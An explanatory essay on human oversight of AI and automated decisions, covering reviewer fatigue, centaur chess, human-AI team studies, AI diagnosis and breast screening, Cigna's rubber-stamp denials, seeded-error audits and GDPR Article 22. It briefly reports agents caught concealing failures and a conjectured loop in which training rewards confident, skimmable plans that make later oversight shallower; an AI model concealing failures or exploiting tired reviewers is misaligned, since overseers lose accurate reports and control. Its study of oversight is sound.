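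The study can't show how much of the bottleneck is review, as opposed to design, testing or finding something worth building. A release can also contain more than it used to. Demirer and colleagues assume in their model that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, unless a stage is fully automated. But if review is a large part of the bottleneck, companies have a strong reason to cut review, and the company in He and colleagues' study had already begun to. By April 2026, almost a third of its pull requests had no human review.

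### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Companies could try to solve the bottleneck by asking people to review more. Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that this would damage the abilities that reviewing depends on, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to the oversight of AI agents.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent is hard because people must pursue their own goal while checking a fast stream of plans, commands and results. They cope by taking shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper argues that over time developers become less familiar with the code and lose some of the skill needed to judge it.

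The last step is a feedback loop. AI developers commonly train their systems on human feedback and often judge agents by how users respond. If a tired user approves a plan because it sounds confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would make the next user's review even more superficial.

There is good evidence that reviewers take shortcuts and get tired, including Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions got longer. The evidence that reviewers lose skill over time is weaker. A decline within one session shows fatigue, which rest might cure, and not a lasting loss of skill. For evidence of the latter, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other uses of AI and automation, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity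 in people who wrote essays with AI. None of the researchers tracked the same developers for years to see whether they got worse at reviewing code.

The feedback loop is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" one. Parts of it have support. For example, users prefer AI models that flatter them, and researchers have caught agents concealing failures. But the paper gives no case where careless approvals were shown to make a later agent harder to oversee. The loop also depends on developers treating approvals as proof of good work. That would be a mistake, because Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 percent of dangerous commands. Even if they approved every safe one, an approval would raise the odds that a command was safe by only about 16 percent.

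Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This reply is only partly convincing, because experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervised the agent. However, nobody has shown that they became better at catching its mistakes.

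Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because a tired person may not read an explanation carefully, and a wrong explanation can mislead them. Better tools also can't help someone who has been approving actions for too many hours. This probably applies to the reviewers studied by He and colleagues, whose workload doubled.

The third objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that they won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training on people's preferences can't reliably produce one if the people giving feedback have stopped paying attention.

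Auto mode raises a harder objection that doesn't depend on future progress, because its automated check already caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks as a supplement to human review, for properties that don't require judgement. Checking whether a command would delete a database often takes little judgement, so a machine can reasonably do it alone. Deciding whether a change does what the company's customers need takes more judgement, but a developer who has stopped reading the code may still be able to do it by using the product.

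## The case for taking the person out

Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and adding the testers' reviews would have caught hardly any more. Results like this support the argument for ending human review wherever a machine does better alone. Human review adds cost, and a reviewer who can overrule a machine will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. This happens more often as the machine gets more answers right, a problem chess players ran into early.

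### Human and computer chess teams

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. The following year, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explains that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

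From 2005, online "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. Kasparov recalls that in the first one, a strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once and were better than the grandmasters at working with them. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that human-computer teams outperformed both the best people and the best machines in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008.

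In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed what the people contributed. They could notice where two programs disagreed and have them look deeper, stop a program from wasting time on an obvious move, or prepare a trap in an opening that the opponent's program usually played. As programs improved, it became harder to find serious disagreements between them or reasons to trust one over another.

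How long people could still help a chess program depended on how much time they had to think. In games of 30 or 60 seconds, they had stopped helping well before 2013. In ninety-minute games, the best teams of people and programs could still beat programs playing alone around 2008, but by 2013 some members of a computer chess forum thought they no longer could. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program playing alone came first and the best team came third.

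People lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and think about a move for days. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), the American player Jon Edwards describes beating the Russian champion in 2017 with a twelfth move that people and machines had both overlooked. Then came much stronger programs that use neural networks. Edwards took the 2020 to 2022 world championship with two wins, but one came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. The other 120 games produced one ordinary win, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

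Those draws show that some of the world's best correspondence players could hardly ever gain an advantage by adding their own ideas. They don't directly compare a team with a computer alone, since both sides had computers. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program has taken over even the job of choosing between programs.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that the human contribution can move elsewhere instead of disappearing. It also points out that proving a team's value requires measuring the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. If a company shows only that its staff do better with AI, it hasn't ruled out that the AI would do just as well or better alone.

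### How a reviewer can make a good machine worse

Shoresh's simulations of chess teams suggest why people stop helping. A person and a machine could in principle still gain a lot from each other, but an expert could identify only a small fraction of the situations where one had an advantage over the other.

Reviewers have the same difficulty. Suppose a machine answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer corrects 60 percent of its wrong answers but also changes 5 percent of its right ones.

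| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 475 | 675 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 495 | 535 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but removes 800 errors in the first and adds 435 in the last. If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and f the share of right answers the reviewer spoils, review reduces errors only when ce > f(1 − e). So e must exceed f/(c + f), which is about 7.7 percent here. The earlier calculation of when review is worthwhile left out spoiled answers, so it overstated the value of review.

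Reviewers tend to overrule a machine less as they come to trust it. They then change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but they also correct fewer mistakes. If they never change anything, their review does no harm but adds nothing, so there is no reason to pay for it.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of evidence on human-AI teams. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together.

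On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two partners. The effect size (Hedges' g) was −0.23, meaning that the teams' average was 0.23 standard deviations below the better partner's. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely results vary. If results follow a bell curve, an average team would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. Teams usually beat people working alone, which may be why the loss is easy to overlook. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

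Teams did worse than the better of human or AI alone when making decisions, such as diagnosing a case or spotting a faked video. They tended to do better when creating content, though only about a tenth of the results involved creation. Results also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to rely on it. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, by the designer Josh Clark (2024), makes the converse point that people who perform a task poorly also supervise it poorly.

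The AI systems in these experiments are long out of date, so the average is a poor guide to how teams perform today. But AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so more tasks are now like the one with the fake reviews.

### AI and doctors since 2025

A large 2025 comparison favours keeping people. Researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written medical cases and found that groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. People and AI made different kinds of errors, which partly cancelled out.

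However, the Max Planck researchers combined diagnoses that people and AI had made separately. In most human review, the reviewer sees the machine's answer first. The physicians who listened to heart sounds in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment gave up correct answers after seeing the machine's. The Max Planck result therefore supports asking a doctor for an independent opinion, but offers little support for asking one to approve the AI's.

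Microsoft's MAI-DxO study, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026, shows how large the gap between AI and doctors can be. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The doctor or AI starts with very little information, asks questions, orders tests at a realistic cost and decides when to give a diagnosis. A program called the Gatekeeper answers the questions and supplies the test results, making up plausible ones for tests that the original case didn't mention. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors with different roles who agree on the next question or test.

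MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83 percent of these cases. Physicians found it in 36 percent with reference materials and 22 percent without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

The study compared the AI with individual physicians and did not test them as a team, but its figures suggest how hard reviewing would be. If a physician is equally likely to solve the cases the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong, then out of 100 difficult cases, only the physician would be right in about 6 and only the AI in about 53. A physician who trusted their own diagnosis whenever the two differed would therefore introduce far more errors than they corrected. The balance would be better if physicians did unusually well on the cases the AI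 gets wrong, but only a test of teams could show this.

The AI's lead may also be smaller in a real hospital, where a generalist with a baffling case would call a specialist. A score for the final diagnosis can also hide weaknesses. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found AI models accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possibilities to consider. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital, but it too will compare the AI's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

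### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is a better model for deciding whether to remove a person, because it tested the change on real patients before hospitals adopted it. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that arrangement or one in which AI rated each woman's risk. In the AI group, most scans went to one radiologist and those with the highest risk went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

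| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent and screening found 29 percent more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

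The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that were found before the next screening or within two years. The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI arrangement would pass if its rate was no more than 20 percent higher than the standard arrangement's. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, as Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The arrangement therefore passed narrowly, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

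Counting interval cancers is a good test because the count doesn't depend on radiologists noticing their own mistakes. If the trial had only measured how often the AI agreed with the second reader, every cancer that the AI caught and the second reader missed would have counted against the AI.

The trial also shows that keeping a person can harm patients. At the rates in the table, the AI arrangement would have found about 75 more cancers among the women who got standard screening. Some of those might never have caused trouble, since screening also finds cancers that grow very slowly. But a health service that insists on two human readers out of caution should also take into account the cancers those readers miss.

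MASAI doesn't support removing radiologists altogether, because at least one read every scan. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI's marks and how much from sending the riskiest scans to two readers. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, said the results might justify using AI to relieve radiologists' workload so that they can do other clinical work (AJMC, 2026).

### Rare errors and shared errors

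As with Meta's accuracy claims, a better average can hide worse errors. People who want to keep human reviewers hope the reviewers will catch the strange, serious mistakes that a machine can't recognise. The evidence is mixed. The Max Planck study found that people's errors differ from AI's, but players in the baggage-screening game missed most of the rarest items.

Supporters of removing the person would use a second machine to check the first, because it never gets tired and can check every case. Its value depends on how much its errors differ from those of the first. If two systems each get 1 percent of cases wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong in one case in 200, which is 50 times as often. A second model with similar training could easily be closer to the second case. Chess programs such as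 Stockfish and AlphaZero work on different principles, which is why choosing between them is worthwhile.

A person can still be useful when two machines disagree, as in freestyle chess, especially if the person gives an opinion before seeing the machines' answers. The need for a person also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that a laboratory might let AI choose routine experiments but require human approval for hazardous or irreversible ones. It warns that requiring approval for everything may slow science down without making it more reliable.

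### Changed conditions

An accurate machine can become inaccurate when its circumstances change, such as when a hospital buys new scanners or scammers learn what a classifier looks for. A human reviewer may not catch the decline. In the heart-sound experiment, most physicians didn't notice the AI getting worse.

Regular audits of a random sample can do better, but the auditor needs a way to find the right answer. In breast screening, missed cancers are eventually discovered, though that can take two years. With a social media post, no later evidence shows whether it was a joke or a threat, so an audit of moderation depends on people who know the language and the rules. If a platform dismisses all of them, it can't tell whether its software is still working.

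This is a strong reason to keep some skilled people, but they don't need to approve every decision. A platform would learn more about its software from a few hundred carefully rechecked posts than from a million quick approvals.

### The right to be heard

Someone who loses an account may know something that isn't in the record, for example that a hacker posted the offending material. Even a careful reviewer who approves the ban beforehand never hears this, because the user doesn't yet know about the ban. Supporters of automation would therefore let the machine make the first decision and move the reviewers to appeals, where users can explain what happened.

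That is a good plan if the company does move them. Camille Hanson's appeal to Meta ended in an automated reply. Appeals also miss many mistakes, so audits have to find those. Few YouTube users appealed when software removed their videos in 2020, and a woman who wrongly gets the all-clear from a screening programme has no reason to appeal.

An AI could also hear the appeals, and might reverse more wrong decisions than an employee with a quota. A user whose comment was deleted may only want the mistake corrected. Someone who has lost a business or a benefit may also want another person to consider their explanation and have to reply to it. Accuracy figures don't measure whether that happens, and it is reasonable to want it even if the AI makes fewer mistakes.

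### Someone who answers for the result

As in the case of Ruth, the overloaded moderator, a reviewer's signature often doesn't show who is responsible for a decision, even though it appears to. It may also protect the people who set the quota from blame.

Those who would remove the reviewer want responsibility for the results to fall instead on the manager who chose the machine, set its limits and can switch it off. This is fairer, because that manager has much more influence than the reviewer over how many mistakes the machine makes. The arrangement works only if the manager knows how well the machine and its controls are working, which Knight Capital's chief executive did not. The manager could use audit results to account for the machine's performance.

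A manager can answer for an error rate more easily than for a single case. If a hospital removed its last radiologist and the AI then missed a tumour, the hospital could compensate the patient and correct the system. It might not be able to tell her why the AI missed the tumour, but a radiologist who missed it might not be able to explain the error either.

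## Signs that human review has become a formality

A manager responsible for an automated system needs to know whether the people reviewing its work would catch a mistake. A clean record isn't enough to show that they would. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded reviewers can stop scrutinising what they approve long before anything visibly goes wrong.

Earlier warnings can come from reviewers' decisions, their number, their authority, and how the organisation talks about them. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so it helps to know how to measure it and what else might have caused it.

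### What an override rate can hide

The override rate is the share of machine decisions that human reviewers change. Companies usually look at this figure first because most systems record it. A rate of zero is strong evidence that review has become a formality if an independent check has found that the machine makes mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, concludes that someone who never overrides such a machine "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

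Other override rates are harder to interpret, because a team that catches every mistake can have the same rate as one that misses most of them. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 decisions and changes 10 of them, or 1 percent. The machine may have made 10 mistakes, all of which the team caught, or it may have made 50, of which the team caught 10 and missed 40.

A company can measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by planting 100 known ones, called seeded errors, among the real cases. If reviewers find 20 of the 100, their true catch rate is probably between 13 and 29 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). If they find 98, it is probably between 93 and 99 percent, so chance can't explain the difference between the two results. With only 20 seeded errors, finding 4 would leave a range of 8 to 42 percent. That is still clearly bad, but the range is too wide to show whether review is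 getting better or worse.

The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how often the machine is wrong. If reviewers catch 20 percent of mistakes and have corrected 10, the machine has made about 50 (10 ÷ 0.2). Uncertainty in the catch rate means the number could be anywhere from 35 to 75, and the range is even wider because chance also affects a count as small as 10.

All this assumes that seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and that they are rare enough not to make reviewers unusually alert. If the company added all 100 to a batch of 1,000 cases, one case in eleven would contain a seeded error. To keep the share to 3 percent, it would have to spread them over about 3,300 cases. The company also has to remove the seeded errors before they do any harm.

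*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends another method, auditing a sample of the decisions that reviewers agreed with. If the team had let 40 mistakes through, an expert who rechecked 100 of its approvals would have more than a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. This method avoids artificial cases, but rare mistakes take far more rechecks to find, as in the payments example.

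*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate doesn't prove that review is good. Reviewers may be changing right answers to wrong ones, so someone has to examine what they changed.

### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for at least twenty years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fake. Airports that use the method typically add fakes to between 1 and 4 percent of bags.

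*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 security officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the officers' scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who were better at spotting fakes were also better at spotting real items. However, officers found 79 percent of the real items and a larger share of the fakes, so an officer who finds 90 percent of fakes will probably find fewer than 90 percent of real weapons.

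One possible reason is that some fakes are recognizable as fakes. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that in about one image in six, the threat lined up badly with the objects around it, such as a bomb lying at an angle in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt were all straight. This made the threat easier to spot, but the effect was small. Officers at the airport studied missed 11.7 percent of fakes, and the researchers estimated that they would have missed 12.8 percent if all the fakes had lined up properly.

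Officers may also come to recognise the fake images. Average scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the data couldn't show whether officers had become better at finding threats or just more familiar with the fakes. Scores can also rise if officers press the button more readily. An officer who pressed it for every bag would find every fake, and the airport's system couldn't separate false alarms from bags rejected for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid.

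Despite these flaws, the method can reveal things that an override rate can't. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, described a study in which detection fell by 2 percent after ten minutes under a heavy workload, then fell faster as the shift went on.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Sometimes the time per case alone shows that nobody is reviewing, because a person can't judge a case faster than they can read it. The best-known example is Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 using a system called PxDx. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

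Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list of those accepted for a given test or treatment. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

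Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, received one of these denials. The letter, signed by a Cigna doctor, said that a $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary. The test had confirmed a deficiency, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer decided that Cigna should pay. Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal such denials.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software, not AI, which it used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that most claims that went through PxDx were paid automatically and that the denials made up less than 1 percent of all its claims. It also said that patients had already been treated by the time their claims were reviewed, and that those who used in-network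 doctors shouldn't have received a bill. Cigna told PBS that automation gave its doctors time for more complex reviews.

These are reasonable arguments for processing cheap, routine claims automatically, but not for having a doctor sign the denials. If comparing two codes takes no medical judgement, Cigna could have told patients that the denial was automatic. If it does take judgement, 1.2 seconds is not enough. That figure is an average, so some claims may have received more attention, but not many. If doctors had spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred, they would have had no time for the other 99.

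Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, as their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows, and a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

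### Time, difficulty and questions

Few cases are as clear as Cigna's. A quick decision may only mean that the case was easy or the reviewer experienced. Failing to slow down for hard cases is a stronger sign. If Ruth, the moderator with the quota of 960 posts, spends thirty seconds on a possible death threat, the same as on obvious spam, the quota is probably setting her pace. Her employer could have someone else rate a sample of posts for difficulty, then compare how long she spent on the hardest and easiest quarters.

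Reviewers should ask for more evidence when a case is hard. If a moderator can open the conversation around a post but never does, she may have stopped reading closely, or her screen may already show everything she needs.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people worked on short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 of these tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it.

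Asking participants how confident they were would have been little help, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they missed the defect. Measuring how busy they were would have been worse, because they spent more of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (about 62 percent) than when they missed it (about 43 percent). They may have been reading or thinking, which looks the same as doing nothing in an activity log.

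### Reviewers who approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in public GitHub projects over seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved the code in 27.9 percent of their earliest reviews and 42.4 percent of their latest, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about all code.

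The researchers think reviewers had got into the habit of approving, because they would expect reviewers whose trust was well founded to keep inspecting the code as closely as before. But if the agents' code had improved, reviewers would also have approved more of it and found less to comment on. The study didn't measure code quality directly, so it can't rule this out. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that doesn't settle the question either, because it includes the time a change spends in a queue before anyone opens it.

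*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, found no steady fall in how varied, technical or constructive the wording of the comments was. A company that scored its reviewers' comments this way would have noticed nothing, even as approvals rose. A more sophisticated analysis did detect changes in individual reviewers' writing, but a change in style doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer has become careless.

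Deliberately planting bugs could show whether the code was getting better or the reviewing was getting worse. Researchers can hardly do this in other people's projects, but an employer can do it in its own and remove the bugs before release.

### How many people could still do the work

A simple check is whether reviewers have enough time to review every case carefully. If 20,000 cases arrive each day and each takes three minutes to review carefully, the team needs 1,000 hours a day. A team of 25 people working eight-hour days has 200 hours, enough to carefully review at most a fifth of the cases.

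The caseload per reviewer can rise without review becoming less careful if better tools have made the work faster. A company can check this by timing careful reviewers with the current tools. However, the cases left for people are often the ones that take longer to review. A company can also make its caseload look lower than it is by including supervisors, or people who spend most of the day on other work, in its count of reviewers.

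It is harder to find out how many people could still do the task without the machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests regularly testing how many deliberately planted faults reviewers find unaided. This is worth testing because experience with an AI tool is no substitute for skill at the task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often used AI agents did no better at fixing hidden defects than people who rarely did. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and beginners 17 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

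A company may have let a skill lapse because nobody needed it any more, as airlines did with navigating by the stars. That is a good explanation if reviewers can judge the machine's answers without the skill and nobody would have to take over if the machine failed.

### What happened to the last person who objected

Only a drill shows whether the person a company has authorized to stop a system can do it in time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends logging these drills, including how long it takes to halt the system. Managers can make the result look better by announcing the drill in advance or holding it when the most experienced person is on duty.

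Reviewers may also have authority that is too risky to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says real authority means that overriding the machine doesn't damage a reviewer's career, even if the employer measures how many cases reviewers complete. The best way to check is to find out what happened to the last person who stopped the system or slowed it down.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases that nurses had recommended denying or were unsure about. She was checking people's work, not software's, and she found serious mistakes. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck when the injury was to the hip. Another had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn baby's. Finding these mistakes took time, and Day cleared fewer cases than many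 of her colleagues. In October 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan and warned that it might fire her if she didn't raise her productivity. She retired in 2022.

Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it expected thorough reviews and didn't allow its doctors to rubber-stamp denials. Managers who criticise an employee for being slow may be right, and Day's experience can't show how Cigna treats reviewers in general. A fair judgement would require comparing the quality of her decisions with her colleagues'. Day said that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

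If no one has ever stopped the system, that may be because it never needed to be stopped. Private interviews with staff about times they considered stopping it would help show whether that is true.

### From "assists" to "handles"

A company's language often changes as its software takes on more work. The company may first say that a tool "assists" reviewers and later that the tool "handles" cases. It may shorten a timetable, as Meta did in 2026, or drop a promised exception, such as human review of every appeal, from the next version of its policy. Anyone can look for these changes by saving dated copies of announcements, help pages and contracts and listing the promises in each.

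New wording may be accurate. If software now handles most cases, a company that says so is more honest than one that still says "assists". The moderation company that drifted kept promising human review of every removal on its policy page after the software had begun removing posts by default. So wording that never changes can also be a bad sign, and it needs checking against caseloads and decisions. A company can also make a promise too vague to be proved false, such as the "key role" that Meta gave people.

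### The signs in three workplaces

| | Cockpit | Trading desk | Moderation queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions** | In a simulator, 12 of 16 pilots drifted off altitude when one altimeter gave false readings | A Citigroup trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click | Meta hasn't published how often people reverse account bans on appeal |
| **Staffing** | The law sets the number of pilots, but not how often they fly by hand | Citigroup's usual monitoring team was on leave | Meta employees describe groups cut by half or two-thirds |
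| **Authority** | Boeing didn't tell 737 MAX pilots about software they might have to counteract | Knight's staff could stop the system but had no written procedure for when to do it | Meta's automated reply told one user that she couldn't request another review |
| **Language** | One pilot alone in cruise becomes "extended minimum-crew operations" | The NYSE promised to keep the quality of its floor auction, but most trading went electronic | "Over the next few years" became about half of review requests in three months |

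The evidence is best for cockpits, because researchers can create faults in a simulator without endangering anyone. The details about Knight and Citigroup are public only because regulators investigated after something went wrong. For moderation, outsiders depend mostly on what Meta chooses to publish and what unhappy employees tell reporters.

### When the measures become targets

Cigna measured how long its doctors spent on cases and sent more than 70 of them a monthly dashboard that let them compare their output, Rucker and Armstrong report. The dashboard listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others understood it as a maximum. Managers could have used the figure to see that doctors were rushing, but by Day's account it made them rush more. Cigna said that it used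 the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and was reassessing its use.

Mitchell and colleagues recognise that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer who has to override 2 percent of decisions can change ones that hardly matter. One who has to spend a minute on each case can leave it open and look at something else, and one who has to request evidence can open files without reading them. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores on fake threats, which gives them a reason to learn what the fakes look like. Managers can also manipulate the results by planting errors that are easy to find.

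An employer can avoid some of these problems by testing the team instead of ranking its members, which also takes much less data. A hundred seeded errors are enough to show whether a team catches nearly everything or only a fifth. When a test has consequences for the person taking it, psychologists strongly recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning that at least 80 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. At Buser and colleagues' airport, officers had to see an average of 214 fakes each in half a year to reach that level. In the last half-year of the study, 82 percent of them hadn't seen enough.

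A team average can hide people who have stopped reviewing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* measured how much doctors edited notes that AI had drafted from their conversations with patients. Doctors changed 9 percent of the words in the median note, but the average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. Some of that variation was between specialties. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34 percent and family doctors 8 percent, perhaps because the AI wrote better notes for family medicine. A clinic could compare its doctors' averages without names attached and, if some doctors in a specialty changed almost nothing, plant a few errors in that specialty's drafts to see whether anyone noticed.

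## Laws that require a human decision-maker

An employer can test whether its reviewers would catch a mistake, but few laws require it to. Minimum-crew rules set the fewest pilots an airliner can fly with, and trading rules require firms to limit their orders. European and British laws on automated decisions are vaguer. They require a person to be involved but mostly leave companies, and eventually courts, to work out what that person has to do.

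### Article 22 and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

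The word "solely" leaves a loophole. If a bank employee clicks "refuse" whenever the software recommends it, the bank can say that a person decided. Regulators don't accept such token review. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that they expect the reviewer to know enough to assess the case and have the power to overrule the software.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked about the data behind this, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the individual factors and their weights trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. Lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score, so neither company could be made to explain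 the refusal.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a person's credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions to the ban, and the German court had to decide whether it had one.

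The judgment makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a person who nearly always follows it. But the judges did not specify how often the person must follow the score for the decision to count as automated, and they relied partly on the gap in legal protection that arises when one company calculates the score and another uses it. It is less clear what the judgment means for a company whose staff review the output of its own software.

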